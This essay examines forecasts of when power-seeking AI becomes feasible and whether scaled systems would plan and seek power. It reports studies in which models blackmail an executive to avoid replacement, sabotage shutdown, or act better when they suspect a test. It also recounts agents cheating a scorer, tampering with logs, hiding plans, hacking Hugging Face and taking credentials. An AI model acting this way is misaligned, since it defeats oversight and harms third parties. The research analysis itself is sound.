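P(feasible by year t) = F(E(t))

The table applies this to Carlsmith's 25% at 1e29 and 65% at 1e35, with a straight line between them. It uses Grok 4 for 2025 and Nesov's projections for later years. The assumed rate of algorithmic improvement is constant from mid-2020.

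| Middle of | Physical FLOP | Effective FLOP at 3-fold a year | Carlsmith's probability | Effective FLOP at 6-fold a year | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5e26 | 1.2e29 | 26% | 4e30 | 36% |
| 2028 | 2e28 | 1.3e32 | 46% | 3e34 | 62% |
| 2031 | 2.2e29 | 4e34 | 62% | 8e37 | over 65% |

Carlsmith's probability passes 50% in 2029 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one. He also subtracted a few points for practical delays, which would make both dates slightly later.

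Kokotajlo used Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model to get his later date of 2033 from the same numbers. The model calculates E(t) from spending, hardware research and algorithmic research, and in it, AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. His date may be later partly because it is for a "singularity", which would come after the first APS system.

This method has become harder to use. Nobody can observe the compute requirement until a system meets it. Estimates of effective compute now differ by several orders of magnitude and barely include the gains from post-training. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, therefore built its 2025 model around METR's task horizons, which evaluators can measure for each new system. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) concedes that the trend in these horizons has flaws but calls it the best single piece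 of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

That model's milestone is an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that task horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 for Lifland.

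*Reevaluating AI 2027* objects that a doubling time of 4 months is faster than any of the fitted trends, which run from 135 to 175 days depending on the success rate and the models included. It puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 70 minutes. Getting from there to a year of skilled work, about 2,000 hours, takes almost eleven doublings, which would last until the autumn of 2029 at 4 months each and until 2031 at 175 days each. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 therefore requires the doublings to speed up even if they start at 4 months each.

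The new method still depends on a guess about how long a time horizon is enough. Kokotajlo had required a three-year horizon at an 80% success rate for an Automated Coder. In the same update, he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which shortened his forecast by about one and a half doublings, or six months. In Cotra's model, the corresponding guess was how much compute a transformative model would need, and a mistake there could move the date by decades.

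## Whether training on short tasks yields long-range planning

Scaling up and fine-tuning short-horizon systems accounts for 35 of the 65 percentage points in Carlsmith's estimate at +12 orders of magnitude, more than any other route. These systems learn mostly from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes, but an APS system may have to carry out plans that last for months. So this route can work only if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, or if a limited amount of extra training can teach the skills that don't.

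### From a StarCraft game to a real campaign

Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, objected in a comment that gaining power in the real world takes far more actions than winning a StarCraft game. He thought that going from thousands of actions to billions would add a few orders of magnitude to OmegaStar's training compute, and that the extra detail to perceive at each step would add a few more.

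He did not calculate the correction, which depends on how compute grows with task length. If compute is proportional to task length, as in Cotra's formula, going from a thousand actions to a billion adds six orders of magnitude. That would raise OmegaStar's 1e34 FLOP to 1e40, not far below her figure for repeating evolution. At four actions a second, a billion actions would take about eight years, which is in her long-horizon range.

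Kokotajlo's replies about practice on many games and not needing robots would remove most of this correction. He also thought taking power required fewer actions than Martin assumed, because a persuasive AI could get other people to do most of the work.

In summing up the disagreement, Martin judged that Kokotajlo's claim about transfer between games mattered less than his claims about robots and persuasion. To him, the result looked like a takeover by a fairly narrow system with specialized abilities. Kokotajlo tentatively endorsed the summary.

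Most of the correction for perception does not apply to Carlsmith's question, because an APS system does not have to control robots or defeat anyone. It could meet the capability condition by persuading people better than any human can. But it would still have to make plans and carry them out, and of Kokotajlo's replies, only the claim about transfer helps explain how it would learn to do that from short games.

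Counting individual actions also exaggerates the difficulty. Someone who starts a company divides the project into parts, divides each part again, and leaves the details until later, rather than planning each keystroke in advance. If every plan has 63 parts, five levels of planning cover about a billion actions, and nobody has to think about more than 63 things at once. StarCraft offers some practice at this, since a player has to manage an economy, armies and single units, but none at the top level of a real plan, such as deciding which company to start, where the results may take years to arrive.

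### Reliability per step

A simple model shows why long tasks are hard even for a system that is good at every part of them. Suppose a task has k steps, the system gets each one right with probability x, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then:

P(success) = x^k

The longest task that the system completes half the time has ln 0.5 / ln x steps, and the longest that it completes 80% of the time has ln 0.8 / ln x steps.

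| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a tenfold reduction in errors allows tasks ten times as long. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step would achieve this, but would hardly show up on a test of single steps. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, task length would double at the same intervals.

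Taken literally, the model implies that a billion-step task would require fewer than one mistake per billion steps. If errors fell with compute as fast as the excess loss does in the Chinchilla formula, twelve orders of magnitude more compute would allow tasks about 70 times longer, but going from a thousand steps to a billion would take about 40 orders of magnitude.

However, no person is anywhere near that reliable, and people still run companies for decades. The model fails because it treats every mistake as fatal. A programmer whose code crashes can fix it and run it again. If an agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors, a success rate of 99% per step takes it as far as 99.9% would without repairs, not counting the steps spent on repairs. How much this helps depends on the task, because a bug that fails a test is much easier to notice and undo than a remark that offends an ally.

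Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues gave language models a long task together with the plan and all the knowledge it required. At each turn, the model looked up the numbers paired with certain words and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

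But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier turns. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before they answered largely did. The experiment supports Kokotajlo on the value of size, but in 2020 developers had not yet worked out the method that largely prevented mistakes from accumulating.

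### METR's measurements

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the task horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Then they ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its results:

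P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take over eight hours from 14 to 31.

| Model | Release or test date | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
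| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is one reason published figures for the same model differ. Even so, the horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

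METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it has tasks that the model often fails. Few of its tasks take a person longer than 16 hours, so the estimate for a very strong model depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR considers all estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not regard its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust either. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* puts the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and larger for recent models.

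The horizons for 80% success are much shorter. Opus 4.6's is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the model failed at a constant rate, as in the simple calculation with x and k, its 50% horizon would be only about three times its 80% horizon, or 3.6 hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a constant failure rate explained METR's earlier results fairly well. It explains the results for Opus 4.6 less well, because the model's success rate declines more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts.

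Repairing mistakes could produce this pattern, but so could differences between tasks of the same length. A model may fail a ten-minute task because it lacks a particular ability, yet complete a ten-hour task that consists of routine work. In that case, part of what looks like long-range planning is just competence at the kind of work the longer tasks contain.

Comparisons between fields suggest that this matters a lot. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons on large software tasks with easily checked results are about 20 times, and possibly more than 100 times, longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of only about four.

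If those ratios applied to a model with a 12-hour horizon, its horizon would be 7 to 18 minutes when clicking through a visual interface and about six working weeks when writing software that a computer can test. A single general ability to plan ahead would not vary that much. The long horizons appear where the agent can find out immediately whether its last step worked, as the calculation about repairs would lead us to expect.

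Martin raised a related problem when discussing Epoch's Direct Approach. A measure based on task length might cover only the easiest 90% of tasks at each length, and progress in AI might depend on the other 10%.

### How developers trained the agents

METR found that models that began as text predictors now complete tasks that take people a day or more. But these models have also trained with slow feedback, so the results don't show that long training horizons are unnecessary.

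Cotra's medium range begins at 1,000 subjective seconds, in which a model reads or writes about 5,000 tokens (3,000 to 4,000 words). DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, and rewarded it only after it had finished its answer. It allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer at first and 65,536 later, or roughly two and four hours of subjective time. Many answers were shorter, but the longer ones were well into the medium range.

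More recent agents have probably trained on longer attempts. *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) describes a programming model that OpenAI trained to continue past the limit on how much text it can take in at once, by condensing its record of the work so far. OpenAI said the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task. One million tokens is about 60 hours of subjective time. OpenAI has not published how long the attempts in training were, and other leading developers are similarly secretive.

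METR and Cotra also measure horizons differently. METR counts the time a person would need, while Cotra counts what the model itself reads and writes. Kwa notes that AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A task that takes a person 12 hours may therefore take the model much less than 12 subjective hours. If so, the gap between the model's training and its performance may be smaller than it looks.

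The share of training that uses slow feedback has grown quickly. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggests that training that model used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for text prediction.

o1 fits Carlsmith's short-horizon route well, since he allowed for some fine-tuning. A model that gets half its training from trial and error is harder to classify, and success with such a model would partly support his longer-horizon route, which contributes 26 points. His total at +12 would stay the same if some of the probability moved from one to the other. But his 25% at +6 would be harder to defend, because slower feedback takes more compute.

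### The cost of learning from long tasks

When the only feedback on an attempt is whether it succeeded, the model receives at most one bit of information per attempt, even though an attempt that is ten times longer uses about ten times more compute. If success is rare, the model receives much less on average, because an expected failure provides little information. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the average is about a hundredth of a bit.

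These effects multiply. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 69-step task half the time, so each success takes about 140 steps. On a task ten times longer, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so each success takes roughly 700,000 steps. In the simple model without repairs, a tenfold longer task therefore requires about 5,000 times as many steps per success. Cotra's formula, in which a tenfold longer horizon requires ten times as much compute, assumes that the developer has some way to avoid this steeper increase.

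In October 2025 Ord examined how well reinforcement learning had scaled for language models, using OpenAI's charts of o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more compute to think about each answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the larger improvement would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart showed much the same slope continuing to o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model.

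Ord then compared reinforcement learning and longer thinking with pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates by Andy Jones and Epoch AI suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking to gain as much as it would from one such step. If reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, it would need about a million times more compute for the same gain.

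| Use of extra compute | Increase for 20% to 80% on a typical reasoning test | Increase equivalent to one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | no estimate | 100-fold |
| Longer thinking | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Developers had nevertheless gained a lot from reinforcement learning, because they started with so little of it. Ord thinks they had already increased the compute used for it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning accounts for half the total cost, as it seems to for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Another millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity.

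That is out of reach for real developers but not for those supplied by the Compute Fairy. Half of Grok 4's compute is about 2.5e26 FLOP. A run that spent 1e35 FLOP on reinforcement learning would use 400 million times as much, which by Ord's rule is worth about 1.4 GPT generations. A run of 1e29 FLOP would be worth less than half a generation. A 400-million-fold increase in pre-training compute would be worth more than four generations, if there were enough text. If these ratios hold, Carlsmith's longer-horizon route would probably achieve less than its compute budget suggests, at least when developers apply it to language models.

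The ratios are rough, however. The factor of a million combines two uncertain conversions, and it would drop to about 30,000 if reinforcement learning took one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as thinking, instead of twice as many. Ord also relied mostly on charts from one company, and on tests whose percentage scores are a poor measure of how long a plan the model can carry out.

Ord concluded that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning had come from teaching models to use longer thinking well, and that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. In *All of Sharmake's Comments + Replies*, Sharmake largely accepts the point about longer thinking but strongly disagrees with another of Ord's claims, and so expects AI to take a different course over the next four to six years.

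METR's results did not show a slowdown in the months after Ord wrote. GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours, and by March 2026 METR had tested a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours. This does not refute him, because developers also improved pre-training and let models reason for longer. He had also allowed for a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning to produce one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, before the gains that needed little compute ran out.

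Ord's distinction between intelligence and longer thinking also matters less for the +12 question than for business, where a company has to pay for the extra thinking every time someone uses the model. Carlsmith's estimate at +12 leaves out cost, so a system that plans well only after thinking for a very long time would still count if it met his other conditions.

### Building up from short tasks

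If a model almost never succeeds at long tasks, developers can train it on shorter ones first and lengthen them as it improves. Sumeet Motwani and colleagues tested this in *h1: Bootstrapping LLMs to Reason over Longer Horizons via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They linked simple school mathematics problems into chains, so that each problem required the answer to the previous one. They started with short chains, lengthened them during training, and rewarded the model only for the final answer.

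The model also improved on harder competition problems outside this training, at best about doubling its original accuracy. Motwani and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that lengthening the chains gradually takes exponentially fewer examples than training on full-length chains from the start. Gradual lengthening avoids the 5,000-fold penalty because the model always works on tasks it can sometimes complete.

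The result supports Kokotajlo's claim that practice on short tasks prepares a system for longer ones. But the researchers supplied the structure of each chain, and the model could already solve most of the individual problems. The model did not have to decide which problems were worth solving, or recognize halfway through that the goal was a bad one. Martin's objection is strongest for these parts of long-range planning.

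*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, derives that the growth rate of task horizons should be proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double. The derivation combines the exponential growth of both compute and horizons from 2019 to 2025 with a model in which spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms.

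Suppose horizons double every 4 months while training compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth slows to a little over twofold a year, as Nesov projects for 2028 to 2031, the doubling time rises to about 7 months. Whitfill and colleagues find that such slowdowns could delay a one-month horizon at 80% success by as much as seven years compared with extending the trend. However, they have little direct experimental evidence for the relationship between compute growth and horizon growth, and their model assumes there will be no software explosion of the kind Davidson and Houlden describe.

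### How long is long enough

In *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo suggests that horizons become easier to extend as they grow. His intuition is that going from one hour to ten is inherently harder than going from one year to ten, presumably because someone who can manage a project for a year already has most of the skills that a ten-year project requires. This could shorten the long wait expected by forecasters who think horizons must grow step by step from hours to decades. He had also argued, more abstractly, that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential, but he became less confident in that argument after others questioned it.

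Another participant in these discussions put the threshold at one month. They thought an AI that could reliably do month-long tasks would face no limits from task length that people don't also face. They meant real work in general, not METR's tasks, but thought the claim was also plausible for well-defined remote work in AI research.

If one month is enough, much of the disagreement about +12 depends on whether developers can train on tasks that long. A working month is about 600,000 seconds, within Cotra's medium range. Her central model gives about 1.3e35 FLOP for training at that horizon from the start, almost exactly +12. Transfer from shorter tasks would lower the figure. If horizons of a year or more are never necessary, her long-horizon anchor no longer applies, and redistributing its weight among the other anchors raises the probability at +12 in the rough version of her mixture from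 49% to 57%.

The case for a one-month threshold is weakest for plans that depend on other people. A year spent building an alliance can't be divided into twelve separate months of work, because a promise made in the first month may matter only in the last. People learn about such delayed effects partly from their own lives and partly from books about other people's. A language model is trained on far more of those books than anyone has read, but its training gives it almost no practice in making a promise and seeing the result a year later.

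## Whether scaled systems plan strategically and seek power

An AI system that completes month-long tasks might not be an APS system. Carlsmith's definition also requires it to plan in pursuit of objectives, using an understanding of what power over people would make possible. Even a system that meets the whole definition might never try to gain power. More training compute could produce any one of these traits without the others.

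### What counts as planning

When Ben Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's report, the two found that they meant different things by "planning". In a feedforward network, information passes once from input to output. Garfinkel did not see how such a network, with fixed parameters, could plan, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. Carlsmith thought it could, at least in principle.

Garfinkel's example was AlphaGo, which combines a neural network that suggests promising moves with a tree search that plays out many possible continuations before the program commits to a move. The network can choose a move without the search, in a single pass, but Garfinkel thought that only the full program plans. A chess player who notices an obvious move can keep imagining how the game would go and settle on a better one, without any new experience of real games. The network alone has one response to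 each position, and more time would not improve it. He conceded that something like a search might happen inside a single pass, but only in a network with a huge number of layers, since each layer performs one step of the computation.

Carlsmith requires only that a system choose its actions by modeling their consequences. The system does not have to improve with extra time or do better on the same problem the next day.

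Kokotajlo expected that larger networks with longer training would eventually learn to search internally. There is some evidence for this from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without its tree search. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, and the network relied on this information to choose its next move. This is a simple form of planning, far short of what a strategic campaign would require.

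| System | Improves with more time | Chooses by modeling consequences |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with tree search | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo's network alone | no | possibly, a few moves ahead |
| GPT-3 answering immediately | no | unclear |
| Reasoning model running as an agent | yes | yes, on at least some tasks |

The argument that AI will seek power relies on planning in Carlsmith's sense. A system can respond to an incentive to gain power only if its choices depend on a model of the world in which power is useful. Carlsmith imagined developers who train several planners that never seek power, and then one whose better simulations show that seeking power would help. He granted that a system might also acquire power-seeking habits without planning, but he found that version of the argument less convincing.

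Garfinkel's sense matters more for whether anyone would notice a system becoming dangerous. A system that learned to take over by trial and error would make many clumsy attempts first, and its developers would presumably correct it. If it could instead improve its plans in an internal simulation that nobody can interpret, its behavior could change from harmless to dangerous with no visible steps in between.

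Garfinkel thought the most relevant evidence that planning can emerge would be models that perform dramatically better when given more "time to think". Reasoning models such as o1 do this. They also take their own earlier output as input, which gives them the simple kind of recurrence that Garfinkel suspected might be enough for planning.

However, extra time also helps with long division, so improvement alone does not show that a model is weighing the consequences of its actions. Reasoning models plan in Carlsmith's sense when they run as agents, compare several ways to finish a job and pick one. But developers produced this ability largely through reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence that size alone would have produced it. Much of the reasoning is written out, which makes it easier to inspect than the hidden simulations Garfinkel worried about, provided the text reflects what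 determines the model's choice.

Leading chatbots can explain what an AI would gain from more power, but they meet Carlsmith's strategic awareness condition only if they use that knowledge in their own plans. Evidence that they do has to come from their actions as agents.

### From planning to power

Carlsmith's argument starts from the fact that money, computing power, influence and continued operation are useful for a very wide range of objectives. A planner with a good enough model of the world will recognize this, so if its developers have given it the wrong objectives, it will generally have a reason to gain or keep power in ways they did not intend. This idea is called instrumental convergence because agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

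He offered it as an empirical prediction, not a logical truth, and cited an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. The experiment shows that agents can learn to gather resources even when the reward is unrelated. But OpenAI was not trying to discourage this behavior, whereas the developers of a commercial system would.

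Garfinkel accepted that for most possible objectives, the best strategy involves harmful steps to gain power. He doubted that we can learn much from this about trained systems. Suppose a toy car can leave its engine off, or start it and then choose among many speeds. Almost all of the car's possible futures require the engine to be on. But a trainer who penalizes the car for starting its engine will soon have a car that leaves it off. Adding a thousand more speeds would multiply the possible futures without making the training harder.

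In another of his examples, trainers teach a robot not to hurt people and not to walk through fire exits. It learns the first rule thoroughly, but because its training building has only one fire exit, it learns to avoid only that door. In a new building, it walks through other fire exits but still hurts nobody. This flaw in its objectives gives it no particular reason to seek power.

Carlsmith found these examples useful, and said that one of his main reasons for optimism was that developers might be able to train systems to dislike bad forms of power-seeking. He worried more about systems that behave well for bad motives. A system trained to do science might first come to want to learn as much as possible, then realize that its developers would correct it if it grabbed resources too early. It would behave well until nobody could stop it, and training would reward the good behavior without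 changing the goal. Carlsmith admitted that this story is rather specific. It also requires a system that can plan around its own training, which the toy car cannot do.

This disagreement is almost independent of the one about compute. Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad gave nearly the same probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Carlsmith also asked his reviewers how likely it was that safe APS systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Kokotajlo answered 75% and Thorstad 0.1%. Garfinkel answered 15%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and considered this their most important difference.

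Thorstad later developed his doubts into a paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which points out that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. People very rarely seek power on that scale, though they often want smaller gains such as a raise.

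He also criticizes a well-known mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation s as the average, over the rewards an agent might have, of how well it could do from then on:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among outcomes. Since a shut-down agent has only one outcome left, most shufflings favor staying on.

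For example, suppose an agent can reach nine outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down. If we shuffle the rewards at random, the best reward belongs to shutdown only one time in ten. In his objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large set of connected, harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep. With 90 such states, the best reward would fall in Dreamland about 91% of the time.

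If real agents would therefore enter Dreamland, designers can easily make them safe. If a clever agent would instead see that all 90 states amount to being switched off, the number of outcomes does not predict what it will do, and the original argument fails too. Thorstad adds that training does not randomly rearrange an agent's values. Many sets of values favor robbing an old woman, but a person who would help her across the street did not avoid them just by luck.

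Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal at all costs. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors for research in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused with sensible reasons. But a model's stated refusal of an outrageous plan doesn't show what an agent would do after days of work on a difficult task.

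In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, defends part of the argument. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by giving it a random ranking of outcomes, and assumes that it picks the option with the highest expected value. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true, but may not be much use for prediction. If one choice keeps open every outcome that another does, plus some others, it is at least as good whatever the agent's goal. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so we can't rank them by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would let it achieve almost any outcome.

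Carlsmith came to a similar view. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work. Some incentive to seek power is not enough, because the agent has to prefer its best attempt at gaining power to the best thing it could do otherwise. His framework can be written as an inequality:

p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > N

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, S is how much the agent values success, F is how much it values the outcome of failure, C is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and N is the value of its best ordinary option.

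Suppose an agent with no scruples values gaining power at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If ordinary work is worth 0.9 to it, it will try to gain power only if its chance of success is above 90%. If ordinary work is worth 0.2, a chance above 20% is enough. When ordinary work is worth 0.9, even a mild dislike of the methods that subtracts 0.1 from the value of trying would rule out the attempt.

An agent that could easily take over the world in many different ways would have a p close to 1, and could choose a method it did not mind. Even a slight preference for ruling would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk relies on this extreme case. He considers it disturbingly plausible if AI improves very quickly, but not inevitable, since other powerful AI systems would exist by then and could help guard against a takeover.

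Seeking power also takes time, so an agent that must finish a program in ten minutes gains nothing from spending a week acquiring more computers. Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but he is much less sure that seeking power would be their best option.

More training compute would mainly make an agent more capable, and so more likely to succeed if it sought power. What its developers reward has more effect on how much it values that success, how much it minds breaking rules, and how content it is with ordinary work. Twelve more orders of magnitude could therefore make power-seeking more dangerous without making an agent more inclined to seek power.

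### From stated wishes to staged tests

Some of the earliest evidence on scale came from questionnaires. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions and gave them to models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models more often chose answers that expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. Answers from models with more training on human feedback also expressed a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

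Perez and colleagues compared models of several sizes, so they could link the answers to scale more directly than most later researchers could. But the models could not act on their answers, and the larger ones also repeated users' opinions back to them more often. A better text predictor might simply be better at giving the answer an AI in a novel would give. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since tested how models act.

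In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), Alexander Pan and colleagues built a benchmark from 134 text adventure games. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to maximize its game score, and it sought more power and behaved less ethically than an agent that acted at random. The trained agent was a small network, so its behavior came from the game score, which often rewarded ruthlessness and favored power, rather than from great scale.

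In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 leading models as email assistants at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In an adapted version, OpenAI's o3 did so in only 9% of runs.

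This is a small example of planning to keep power, since the models worked out that a secret gave them leverage and used it to stay in operation. But the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to stay in operation. All the models came from about the same period, so the gap between 96% and 9% is probably due more to differences in training than in compute.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Models may thus behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so a low rate of misconduct in an obvious test would not be very reassuring.

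Shutdown tests are harder to interpret. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, and some did so despite instructions not to interfere. But in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. That model, at least, seems to have resisted because it had a strong tendency to complete its task and its instructions were unclear, not because it wished to survive.

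In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. This is a modest form of strategic awareness, since a model can detect that it is being tested without using that information in a plan. If recognition keeps improving as models grow, staged tests will become less informative about the systems that matter most for the +12 question.

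### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an artificial test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack that nobody had asked for on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first explained that an agent had become "hyperfocused" on maximizing its score and had gone looking for the answers, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026).

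The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk of METR, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, who had written the report on biological anchors six years earlier. They studied July 7 to 13, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack.

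According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the problems were impossible to solve honestly. The agents split up the work of studying the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that work. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

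The agents clearly planned, in both Garfinkel's sense and Carlsmith's. They pursued a goal for days, changed their approach as they learned more, and chose intermediate steps for what they would make possible. They also showed some strategic awareness. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents tried to hide their plans, and over two months gained access to a group of computers inside OpenAI and obtained secret credentials.

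Whether the agents sought power depends partly on how power is defined. Their final aim seems to have been as narrow as a test score, but to achieve it they acquired access to computers, credentials and the cooperation of other agents, which are all forms of power. This is what we would expect if Carlsmith's argument is right. It also counts against Thorstad's hope that models with a good understanding of morality would seldom exploit a badly specified goal. But these accounts don't show the agents trying to control people or keep their access for its own sake, so the incident is not an example of the much stronger ambition that Thorstad thinks anyone arguing for catastrophe has to establish.

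Some of the agents' conduct does not fit simple score-maximizing or self-protection. Mother Jones describes agents that accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group, which they called "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". One wrote that it should obey the collective. At least one other agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. The agents that helped the group may have valued its score, or they may have followed what they read on the message board, as language models often follow the text in front of them. The difference matters because an agent that adopts its companions' aims might be harmless among different companions.

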